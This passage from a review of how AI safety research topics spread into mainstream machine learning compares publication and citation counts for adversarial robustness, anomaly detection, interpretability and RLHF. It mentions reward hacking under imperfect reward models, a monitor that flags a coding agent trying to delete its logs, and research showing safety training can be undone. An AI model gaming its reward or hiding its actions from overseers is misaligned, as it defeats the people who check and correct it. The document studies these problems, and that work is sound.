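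Nobody seems to have measured how many authors or citations the two literatures share. A study could count how many researchers with recent red-teaming papers appear on Carlini's list before 2022. If most do, red-teaming has grown largely because people who already studied attacks changed targets, whereas if few do, the topic has brought new people into safety research. Some leading researchers, including Carlini, Tramèr and Song, did make that change, but senior researchers are a poor guide to the hundreds of students who may have started with chatbots.

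### Did adversarial examples crowd out other problems?

Critics have long worried that the field concentrated on the wrong problem. Small pixel changes are a convenient simplification, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of malicious software, which only has to evade a detector and need not resemble any harmless program. Similarly, someone uploading a pirated picture can rotate it to get past a copyright filter. In their agenda, they advised researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplification.

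Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige drew attention away from related problems, which is a stronger claim because it concerns what researchers would otherwise have done. Work on robustness offers some support for it, since few researchers by 2022 were studying large distortions or unforeseen attacks. *OODRobustBench* (2023) reported that researchers also knew little about whether a defence against adversarial examples still worked when the images came from a different source.

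The same benchmark also contains evidence against the charge. It describes ordinary accuracy under distribution shift as extensively studied, so a large literature on this closely related problem developed despite the popularity of adversarial examples. Many researchers were also working on calibration by 2022. There was still little research that combined topics, such as calibration under attack or the detection of anomalies that an adversary has disguised. This work requires expertise in two fields, which may explain the neglect just as well as prestige does.

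Defenders of adversarial robustness research gave two reasons for studying a narrow problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) pointed out that a classifier can beat people on ordinary images and still do no better than guessing under attack, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses. Carlini added that testing against an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case, because a failure that a determined attacker cannot cause is unlikely to happen by chance.

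Researchers also meant small pixel changes as a minimum test, because a model that fails when an attacker can make only tiny changes will also fail when the attacker has more freedom. Rando and colleagues criticize the field's record but still recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, because researchers can tell whether they are making progress on them.

The FAR.AI essay connects the problem to alignment because many alignment proposals use one AI system to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model scores the main model's answers. If the reward model has weaknesses like those of image classifiers, training can push the main model towards answers that earn high scores without being good. On this argument, work on adversarial examples served other parts of the safety agendas even if it was intended only for image classifiers.

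Publication counts allow a rough check on the charge that work on adversarial examples crowded out other research. Between 2019 and 2024, US output on adversarial machine learning fell slightly, while US safety research as a whole grew by two thirds. This is consistent with researchers leaving a fashionable topic for other work. But language models became popular in the same years and could have produced the same pattern without any crowding out. Settling the question would require tracking what individual researchers worked on before and after they took up adversarial examples.

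Hendrycks and Woodside thought adversarial robustness helped to build a safety community within machine learning, a benefit the charge leaves out. If the topic drew in researchers who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable, it may have made more people available to work on related problems.

### Anomalies, confidence and unfamiliar conditions

A program that checks photographs of skin for cancer needs robustness to distribution shift if a clinic buys a new camera, and anomaly detection if someone uploads a picture of a tattoo. It also needs calibration, so that doctors know how much to trust the probabilities it gives.

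In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline for anomaly detection in neural networks. A classifier usually assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the baseline flags an input if the highest probability is low. Suppose a program that classifies pictures of skin gives its best guess a probability of 97% for an ordinary mole and 41% for a tattoo. With a threshold of 60%, it would accept the first picture and send the second to a doctor. The method needs no extra training, so later researchers could easily compare their own detectors with it.

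The baseline's weakness is that neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. A badly calibrated network might classify the tattoo with 95% confidence, and the baseline would not flag it. According to the 2021 agenda, newer detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as an anomaly if they had not seen such noise before.

Research on anomaly detection is published under several names. Hendrycks and colleagues listed out-of-distribution detection, open-set detection and one-class learning as areas that study the problem. In open-set detection, a classifier must detect inputs that belong to none of its categories, such as a photo of a species that a bird-recognition app was not trained on. In one-class learning, a model is trained on examples of only one kind of thing, such as the sound of a healthy engine, and then used to detect anything that differs.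 A search for "anomaly detection" alone would miss many papers on open-set detection and one-class learning.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that anomaly detection had many researchers "after many years of community building", and that calibration had perhaps about three times as many. These are impressions, but the one about anomaly detection is fairly credible. Hendrycks had helped to found the modern topic and wanted more people to join it, so he had little reason to exaggerate how many already had.

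Most of this research concerned images. Hendrycks and Woodside thought anomaly detection for text models was more neglected, as was detecting anomalies that an adversary had designed to look normal. The areas most relevant to language-model safety were therefore the least developed when chatbots became popular.

### Why so few "monitoring" papers appear in the counts

The 2021 agenda put anomaly detection and calibration under monitoring. The tracker counts only 53 conference papers under "monitoring", and Silva and Oduro's data include about 18. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that almost nobody took up this part of the agenda.

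The counts use a narrow definition of safety research. A program that reads a coding agent's actions and raises an alarm when the agent tries to delete its logs qualifies. A better way to spot unusual skin photographs is classed as reliability research instead, as is most work on calibration and distribution shift.

Comparison with Roytburg and Miller's broader definition suggests how much research the narrower heading leaves out. About 580 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, and that Silva and Oduro also screened, went into the reliability class. Not all of these concern anomalies, calibration or distribution shift, since the class also includes attacks on image classifiers. But if even one in ten did, that would be about 58 papers, three times as many as in Silva and Oduro's whole monitoring category.

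In 2024, ETO found a cluster of papers on out-of-distribution detection. This also suggests a larger topic, because the map grouped the papers by their citations, regardless of what their authors called the work.

### Adoption by the four signs

Adversarial machine learning has the best data. ETO counts 8,984 articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024 and gives China's share as 27%, which implies a total of about 33,000, or about 1.8% of all AI articles from those years. ETO's topic is broader than Carlini's list, since it includes other kinds of attack and possibly some work on image generation.

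That share seems to have fallen in the two countries that publish the most:

| Growth in annual output, 2019–2024 | Adversarial machine learning | All AI research | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −9% | 35% | 66% |
| China | 105% | 119% | 365% |

Even in China, where output doubled, adversarial machine learning grew a little more slowly than AI research as a whole. India, in third place with 3,848 articles, increased its output by 395%, so the worldwide share may have held up better. ETO's topic may also exclude many of the jailbreak papers written since 2023, in which case part of the apparent decline reflects a change in terminology.

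Articles on adversarial machine learning are cited more than AI articles in general, but the most highly cited ones raise the average considerably. US articles on the topic average 43.3 citations. Without the 854 that rank among the most cited tenth worldwide, the average falls to about 13, compared with 11 for all US AI research and 18 for US safety research, calculated in the same way. The Chinese averages are in the same order, with about 12 for adversarial machine learning, 9 for all AI and 14 for safety. The topic also has readers in computer security. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* examined the ten most cited cybersecurity articles from 2017 to 2022 and found that many dealt with machine learning, including attacks on it.

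Authorship is the clearest sign of adoption. The founding papers came from North America, but nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese and the tenth is in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads with 545 articles. Among companies, Microsoft (140), Tencent (128) and Alibaba (125) publish the most, and the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, contributed to 36. Outsiders have taken over the subject, but the 2016 safety agenda had little to do with this because the topic was already spreading by then.

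Red-teaming scores well on the number of papers and their share of safety research at the main conferences. Its citations are hard to compare with those of older topics because most of its papers are recent. Authorship is the least certain of the four signs of uptake, because nobody knows how many red-teaming researchers previously worked on image classifiers.

The evidence on numbers and authors shows that machine learning researchers widely adopted anomaly detection, but it is too imprecise to rank the topic exactly. The topic's most cited paper had about a tenth as many citations in 2022 as the leading paper on adversarial examples, which suggests a smaller field. There is no reliable figure for anomaly detection's share of machine learning research, because papers use so many names for the topic. It is also hard to separate the safety agendas' influence from that of Hendrycks's earlier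 work, since he helped establish the topic four years before he made it part of a safety agenda.

Calibration probably had more researchers than anomaly detection, but it is weaker evidence of interest in the agendas because it is also useful outside safety. Weather forecasters and doctors need trustworthy probabilities for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Distribution shift also matters to anyone who uses a model outside the laboratory. *OODRobustBench* cites six works from 2019 to 2022 to support its statement that researchers had studied distribution shift extensively. Hendrycks is the first author of only one, and the other five each have a different first author.

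## Interpretability

Interpretability is the largest safety subfield at the main conferences, but publication counts often combine two literatures under that name. Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to give people reasons for a model's outputs, while mechanistic interpretability research aims to work out the computations inside the model. The two began in different communities and have grown at different rates.

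### Explaining an output and tracing a computation

Many XAI methods explain a decision without examining the model's internal workings. Feature attribution, for example, might show that a missed payment counted heavily against a loan applicant and that the postcode hardly mattered. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra £200 of income a month. These explanations could be for the applicant, the bank's staff or a regulator.

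In mechanistic work, researchers typically change something inside the model and watch what happens. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe a common method called activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. Suppose researchers want to know where a language model keeps track of which landmark a sentence is about:

1. They give it "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it answers "Paris", and they save the activations, the numbers that each component inside the model produces.
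2. They change the landmark to the Colosseum, and the model answers "Rome".
3. They run the Colosseum sentence again, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", that component helps to carry the information about the landmark.

Repeating the third step for other components can reveal a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a particular task. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into features that are easier to name. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to test whether the activations contain a given piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun.

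*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, counts work as mechanistic only if researchers manipulate a model's internals directly to establish a causal claim. Others use the word more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses: causal studies of internals, any study of internals, any work by members of the mechanistic community, and interpretability research in general.

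Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the field's history. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the most important pixels. Language processing researchers had been studying the internals of their own models since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Olah's colleagues moved to language models in 2021 without engaging much with this older community, and often reinvented its methods. Some of the growth in "mechanistic" papers therefore continues a topic already established under other names.

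### Two rates of growth

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for several phrases:

| Phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

Publications on explainable AI doubled in two years. Publications on mechanistic interpretability grew almost eightfold, but there were only three to begin with. In 2024 there were still 85 publications on explainable AI for every one on mechanistic interpretability.

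The evidence from the main conferences is very different. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 617 papers from two successive years of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The researchers searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", and a language model removed papers that were mainly about something else. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each remaining paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88%, so percentages based on them are approximate.

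| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 → 2024 | 17.7% → 23.4% | 18.4% → 11.1% |
| ICML, 2023 → 2024 | 7.9% → 17.3% | 23.7% → 24.7% |
| ICLR, 2024 → 2025 | 19.6% → 30.1% | 15.2% → 15.3% |

Based on these percentages, mechanistic papers rose from about 41 to 92 in a year, while feature attribution papers rose from about 44 to 59. The largest group, with 31% of papers on average, was concept-based explanation, which looks for human ideas such as "striped" inside a model. It belongs partly to both literatures because it includes work on sparse autoencoders. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used a different method and found a similar number of mechanistic interpretability papers, with 100 at three venues in 2025 after 3.7-fold growth.

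Mechanistic papers therefore made up about a quarter of explainability research at the latest of these conferences, but the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" rarely appeared in Web of Science. This is partly because mechanistic researchers have published much of their work on blogs and forums, which research databases do not list, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note. Many researchers also study a model's internals without calling the work mechanistic.

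People who use explanations have been slower to change. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used XAI methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and only four mechanistic interpretability.

### Counting preprints by keyword

Preprint servers are a better place to look for mechanistic interpretability work than journal databases. In a typical keyword count on arXiv, the compiler searches only titles and abstracts for any of several phrases related to a topic, and counts each matching paper once. The compiler limits the search to relevant subject categories, such as machine learning, and sorts the results by submission date.

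The counts depend heavily on the choice of search phrases. A 2026 set of counts for 23 safety topics at first included the bare word "interpretability", which matched papers from almost all of machine learning. For example, an abstract about forecasting electricity demand may mention in passing that the new method "offers better interpretability". Dropping the word and keeping narrower terms for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing cut the count severalfold. A separate search used phrases specific to AI safety as a whole.

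| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 34 | Not given |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

The number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability grew about 19-fold in five years, rising by only 17% in 2022 but by 156% in 2025. From 2021 to 2025 the topic grew 9.5-fold and safety as a whole grew 10.9-fold, so mechanistic work roughly kept pace with the field. It fell behind until 2024, then caught up over the following year. The two searches use different phrases, so the first column is not a subset of the second.

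Keyword counts probably overstate the growth of interpretability research. The term "mechanistic interpretability" was new in 2020, and a paper from that year could describe the same kind of experiment as a later paper without using any of the search phrases. As the term became fashionable, more researchers had a reason to put it in their abstracts.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone returned papers on biological and physical mechanisms, including research on brain tumours, while adding "neural networks" excluded too many relevant papers. They settled on combining "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". In a medical database, even that search would have required sorting the results by hand.

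### A smaller share of a much larger field

In Silva and Oduro's data, the group that combines interpretability with monitoring grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5% because other safety research grew faster, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean a loss of interest. To keep its 2020 share, the group would have needed about 717 papers in 2025.

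Monitoring hardly affects this result, because it accounts for only 18 of the group's 779 papers over the six years. Even if all 18 were from 2025, 399 of the group's papers that year would be about interpretability.

This count excludes most XAI research because Silva and Oduro class it as reliability or ethics. Only 31 papers come under the ethics heading for explaining decisions to the people affected, compared with 761 under interpretability. Another 70 ethics papers concern ways to contest or reverse a decision. Explaining decisions to the people they affect is often given as a reason for XAI, but few papers at these venues make it their main subject.

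### Whether other researchers use the work

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied whether interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing, which is a more direct test of adoption than a paper count. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of every ACL and EMNLP conference paper from 2018 to 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and examined 556 influential or influenced papers by hand.

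The two conferences published 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the long-running subject tracks that Mosbach and colleagues compared. To limit the influence of a few famous papers, they calculated how often a randomly chosen paper from one track had more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another. Among 2023 papers, an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher than interpretability on this measure that year.

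Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the interpretability track. This is limited evidence of influence, because most language-processing papers are on other subjects, and Mosbach and colleagues found that the track's share of outside citations was not unusual. The result also depends on the classifier they used to assign papers from other venues to tracks, which distinguished interpretability from other work with 78% and 88% accuracy on two test sets.

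The survey gives a better idea of what outsiders do with the research. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. The typical outsider used its concepts "sometimes" in daily work. Most respondents thought progress in language processing would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability were more sceptical about this than outsiders.

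The influence of interpretability research on the most important models and methods was less clear. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers and found that more than a third of those from outside the field proposed new methods. But of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. In the survey, 31% of respondents said that interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, while 72% considered it very important for research on bias.

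These results are good evidence that outsiders read and use the research, but they don't isolate mechanistic work. The study's category includes any paper that mainly aims to understand how language systems behave, including their limitations and robustness. It leaves out most of the blog posts in which the mechanistic literature developed, as well as papers first published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR that weren't linked by citations. The survey may also have attracted people who already liked the subject.

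A later paper by some of the same researchers, including Marius Mosbach, is more critical. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 findings as showing mostly conceptual influence, and says that most citations do not credit interpretability with changing how someone trained, designed or evaluated a model. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice, at least one reviewer complained about a lack of practical use.

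Orgad and colleagues blame incentives as well as methods. Reviewers accept a new technique without asking for an application, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Interpretability methods also often did worse than prompting or further training in AxBench, a test of methods for steering language models.

Interpretability research has also had successful applications. Researchers have used findings about where models store facts to edit individual facts without retraining the whole model, and Anthropic examined internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. Orgad and colleagues consider such cases a small part of the literature.

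### The European data protection law

Adoption can also have causes outside research. Toner and Acharya conjectured that the prospect of a legal right to explanation under the EU's 2016 data protection law helped the EU come a close second to the United States in interpretability research.

The EU's second place in interpretability is weak evidence that the law increased its research there. The EU also came second in reward learning, where the law created no comparable demand. The order differed in robustness because China's output grew rapidly. The EU's rank in interpretability is therefore less unusual than a comparison with robustness alone suggests, although its reward-learning output had grown little in recent years.

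The timing fits the conjecture but does not establish it. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two publications using "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2017 and 22 in 2018, the year the law began to apply. But interpretability research was growing in the United States too, and neural networks were spreading into more products at the same time. Some of the literature also predates the law. The most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters, on seeing what happens inside image classifiers, dates from 2014.

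The data protection law visibly influenced one branch of XAI, counterfactual explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Wachter and others as a source for these explanations, and that paper's title names the law. Nine of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used such explanations.

Only three of the 34 respondents gave regulatory compliance as a goal of their project, compared with 20 who wanted to increase trust and 18 who wanted to debug or improve a model. This counts against the idea that legal duties motivate most users of XAI. However, 24 respondents worked at universities, and the published results do not show how many were in Europe. A law can also affect research through funding, even if the researchers have no interest in compliance.

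A better test would compare the EU's share of interpretability papers with its share of other machine learning papers before and after 2016. If both rose together, the general growth of European research would be enough to explain the increase. The law probably influenced work on explanations for individuals somewhat, but there is little evidence so far that it drove interpretability research as a whole.

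### How much of it the authors regard as safety research

Paper counts cannot settle how much interpretability research is safety research, because classifiers apply their own definitions of safety regardless of why a paper was written. Only 2% of the interpretability abstracts in Silva and Oduro's safety class mention harm to people or social groups. The other 98% may still be related to safety, since a paper on detecting deception in future models could be motivated by catastrophic risk, which does not by itself count as such harm.

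Probably only a small minority of XAI authors think of their work as safety research. Silva and Oduro's screening put only 19% of Roytburg and Miller's explainability papers in the safety class. That class includes studies of internals with no stated safety purpose, so the proportion of authors may be even lower.

Mechanistic interpretability has closer links to safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe its community as a movement of AI safety researchers who set themselves apart from the older language-processing community. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite that history but write that both communities share the goal of AI safety. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they share this goal. Respondents' most popular reasons for valuing interpretability were understanding what models can and cannot do (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making them more trustworthy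 (59%) and making them more capable (50%).

The mechanistic label has also become a less reliable sign of an author's motives. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, money and social pressures now encourage natural language processing researchers to use it for work they might once have called "analysis". A researcher who has studied grammar in neural networks since 2017 could therefore appear in a 2025 count as a newcomer to safety. Surveying researchers would be more informative than reclassifying their abstracts, especially if the survey separated those who entered through the safety community from those who adopted the label later.

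## Reward learning and alignment training

Reward learning started as a robotics topic and became a standard step in building chatbots. The chatbot version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. The number of preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but counts of safety research at conferences include only a few hundred papers on alignment training.

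### Robots that learn from people

Toner and Acharya thought it made sense that their reward-learning clusters belonged to human-robot interaction, because researchers had used reinforcement learning most in robotics.

With two of the main methods, a robot learns different things from the same behaviour. Suppose a gardener pushes a wheelbarrow around a flower bed to reach the shed. In learning from demonstrations, the robot copies the route, and may keep making the detour in winter when the bed is empty. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot looks for a goal that would explain the route, such as reaching the shed without crushing flowers, and can then go straight across in winter. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to the agendas' concern with giving systems the right goals, but several goals can explain the same behaviour, and the gardener may have taken the detour because they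 prefer walking on gravel.

The most cited work in these clusters was a 2009 survey of learning from demonstrations by Brenna Argall and others. Two papers on inverse reinforcement learning, from 2004 and 2000, came next. All three appeared at least seven years before the 2016 agenda, which supports Toner and Acharya's view that reward learning fit awkwardly with AI safety. But they knew of individual researchers who had taken up the topic because they worried about badly specified goals.

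*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) searched for studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from real participants, and dates the emergence of RLHF in robotics to those years. But Toner and Acharya had already found a cluster on teaching robots through feedback, so part of this literature probably continues older work under a newer name.

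### From video games to chatbots

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts the method's history with systems such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and a model learned to predict the scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and others applied a similar idea to Atari video games. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one with better play. A model learned to score play in a way that predicted these choices, and the agent trained to earn high scores. Because the model did the scoring, people had to judge only some of the agent's play.

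Christiano and one of his co-authors, Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2016 agenda, so this work is directly linked to it, unlike the founding papers on adversarial examples. The idea was older. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents itself as the successor to a 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, so the topic already had enough papers to review when the Atari experiments appeared. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces the language-model branch to a 2018 paper on whether learned reward models could align more capable systems with human values.

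Researchers first used the method on language models in 2019, then to improve summaries in 2020. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the standard recipe, and the company said it had trained ChatGPT in almost the same way. Lambert describes three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
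2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this step.
3. The main model answers more prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

A common form of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with this probability:

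*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The third step then looks for the model *π* that maximises:

average reward − *β* × *D*(*π*, *π*_start)

*D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. Training without this penalty makes reward hacking more likely, because the reward model only approximates what people want.

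RLHF spread gradually. Lambert recalls that many companies doubted they needed it after ChatGPT appeared, and that open research groups could not afford preference data costing $100,000 to $1 million. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, simplified the method by training the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. After several successful models later that year, researchers spent much of 2024 producing variants of DPO.

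A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preferences with a program that checks the model's answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. Lambert regards RLHF as the bridge to this method, which developers use to train models that reason step by step.

### Thousands of preprints, hundreds of safety papers

The 2026 preprint counts that showed the growth of mechanistic interpretability also cover RLHF. The search terms included reward models, DPO and preference optimisation. The last column compares the results with those from the separate search for AI safety as a whole.

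| Year | Preprints on RLHF and related methods | Number for every 100 AI safety preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 7 |
| 2022 | 43 | 10 |
| 2023 | 275 | 31 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 46 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 47 |

The number of RLHF preprints grew 71-fold in four years, while the number of AI safety preprints grew 11-fold. Almost all of the difference arose in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 the two grew at about the same rate. The early figures understate the amount of reward learning research, because the search terms would miss most robotics papers and the name DPO did not exist before 2023.

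Reinforcement learning as a whole grew much less as a share of research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* found about 138 papers on it at five conferences in 2017, or 5.6% of all papers, and 1,202 in 2025, or 6.1%. The study links a later wave of the growth in paper numbers to RLHF and reasoning.

The tracker lists 457 safety papers on alignment training at the main conferences for 2019–2026. Silva and Oduro list 398 at their ten venues for 2020–2025, about an eighth of the 3,130 preprints from 2021–2025. This ratio makes differences in definition look more important than they are, because conferences reject most submissions and many preprints from 2025 would not appear in proceedings until 2026. If a quarter of the preprints from 2021–2024 had reached these venues by 2025, that would be only about 340 papers.

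The classification rules are better evidence that conference counts of safety papers leave out a lot of RLHF research. Silva and Oduro assign work on performance, efficiency or generalisation to general machine learning. Their safety category would therefore exclude a way to halve the memory that DPO needs or a reward model for better maths answers, but include a method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison while still letting it help with chemistry homework.

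Much of the literature seems to be of the first kind. Lambert describes RLHF as largely a way to shape answer style and other qualities that are hard to specify, with safety as an early and popular application. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that preference training for models that handle both images and text mostly aims at helpfulness, especially preventing invented details. Few such studies targeted harmlessness, possibly because suitable data were scarce.

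The meaning of "alignment" has also widened. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), language-processing researchers traditionally used the word for tasks such as matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of its English translation. They now use it for making a model's output meet human expectations, which includes following instructions.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined what alignment researchers try to align models with. They filtered 37,260 abstracts from a large archive of language-processing papers by keyword and topic. Annotators then read 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 papers on alignment. The final review covered 281 papers that dealt with text and socially desirable behaviour. The most common label for the alignment target was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not clearly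 state one. Safety dominated among the stated targets.

In 75 of the 281 papers that Dönmez and Falenska selected, alignment meant optimising a model for people's preferences. They found that the available preference data shaped these papers, which rarely dealt directly with the values behind people's choices. Their selection favoured papers with a social aim, so vague targets may be even more common in RLHF research generally.

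### Does absorption count as adoption?

On one reading, RLHF is the clearest case of machine learning researchers adopting a safety idea. People concerned about alignment developed it for language models, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories now use it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists this kind of training as safety work, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do it, and notes that most of the industry funds it. Outsiders have also taken up the theory. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, cites papers on human feedback from the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*. On this reading, if RLHF no longer looks like a safety topic, it is because the idea was adopted so widely.

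Researchers may instead have adopted the technique without taking up the safety question. A company that wants a more pleasant chatbot has good reason to use RLHF, whatever it thinks about the dangers of AI. In statements quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, OpenAI said it used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", whereas Google said it used the method to "further improve Bard", its chatbot at the time.

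Critics also doubt that RLHF makes models safe. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) calls it a way to adapt a model to a domain, and argues that it could guarantee safety only if human preferences let training remove every unsafe ability the model started with. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites experiments in which further training or the removal of some neurons undid a model's safety training. This criticism is serious, but it does not settle the dispute over adoption, because researchers can take up a safety question and answer it badly, as they did with many defences against adversarial examples.

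Research on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers gives more direct evidence of whether the question spread. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the dataset and found quality problems and no clear concept of harmlessness. It also surveyed the 100 most influential papers that cite the original study, and found that this literature presents some limitations of the data as an unavoidable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Other researchers therefore adopted a safety goal along with the data, but often without asking what "harmless" should mean.

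Reward hacking is one safety problem that did spread with RLHF. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed it among five problems in 2016, and anyone who trains a model against an imperfect reward model runs into it. Lambert devotes a chapter to this kind of over-optimisation and lists needlessly long answers among the known side effects of RLHF. Engineers have a commercial reason to fix this, so they can work on it without caring about the wider safety agenda.

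Better data on motivation would help separate the two readings. Silva and Oduro's ratings of motivation cover only papers that passed their screening. A new study could take a random sample of all RLHF preprints and record whether each one's main stated aim is safety, usefulness, reasoning or lower cost. Its classifier would need careful checking, since two language models agreed only moderately on Silva and Oduro's version of this question. Authors may also mention safety because it is fashionable.

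Researchers' choice of measurements is a sign of interest in safety that is harder to fake. If researchers had taken up the safety question, papers on general methods such as new variants of DPO would routinely test whether the trained model gives dangerous help, misleads users or exploits its reward, and would report even bad results. If they had taken up only the technique, most papers would report just chat quality, maths scores and training costs. A more capable model may do better on some safety tests anyway, so the strongest evidence would come from cases where researchers accepted a less useful model to get a safer one.

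Researchers outside AI safety have clearly adopted reward learning as a topic. The few hundred conference papers show that some also adopted the safety question, but nobody has measured what proportion of RLHF researchers they are. Among the alignment-training papers that Silva and Oduro class as safety, 17% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of all safety papers, although this measure does not capture concern about catastrophic risk.

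### When people cannot judge the answers

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Comparing two apologies to a customer is easy, but few people could compare two computer chip designs. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists RLHF under value learning and has a separate heading, scalable oversight, for cases where direct evaluation is impossible or impractical.

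Besides debate, the taxonomy gives three examples of scalable oversight. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier parts, AI assistants answer them, and the next model learns from the combined result. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained on simpler tasks help people judge the answers to harder ones. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

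Scalable oversight has spread much less than RLHF. The tracker lists 164 papers on it (about 0.3% of all accepted papers), and Silva and Oduro list 113 (about 0.2%). Both datasets include about three times as many papers on alignment training, even without counting the RLHF papers that they class as general machine learning.

The comparison depends on how scalable oversight is defined. A reward model addresses the problem as the 2016 agenda described it, because it extends a limited number of human judgements to many new answers. In this sense, part of scalable oversight became standard practice along with RLHF. The low counts apply to the harder problem of overseeing work that people cannot judge reliably even when they have time to examine it.

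Some research could belong to either value learning or scalable oversight. Lambert describes a shift from human preferences towards AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. Developers may choose AI feedback because it is cheaper than hiring people, or because the answers are too difficult for people to assess. In one well-known form, Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. The taxonomy puts this under value learning. A classifier that put such papers under scalable oversight would make that topic look considerably larger.

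## Machine ethics and fairness

The agendas included work on systems that can represent and apply moral considerations. Researchers outside the founding groups have taken up part of this problem, especially since 2023, but they have published little so far. The literature on fairness and privacy is much larger.

### Where the conference counts put machine ethics

Neither the tracker nor Silva and Oduro have a category for machine ethics. Judging by the category definitions, the papers probably end up in several places:

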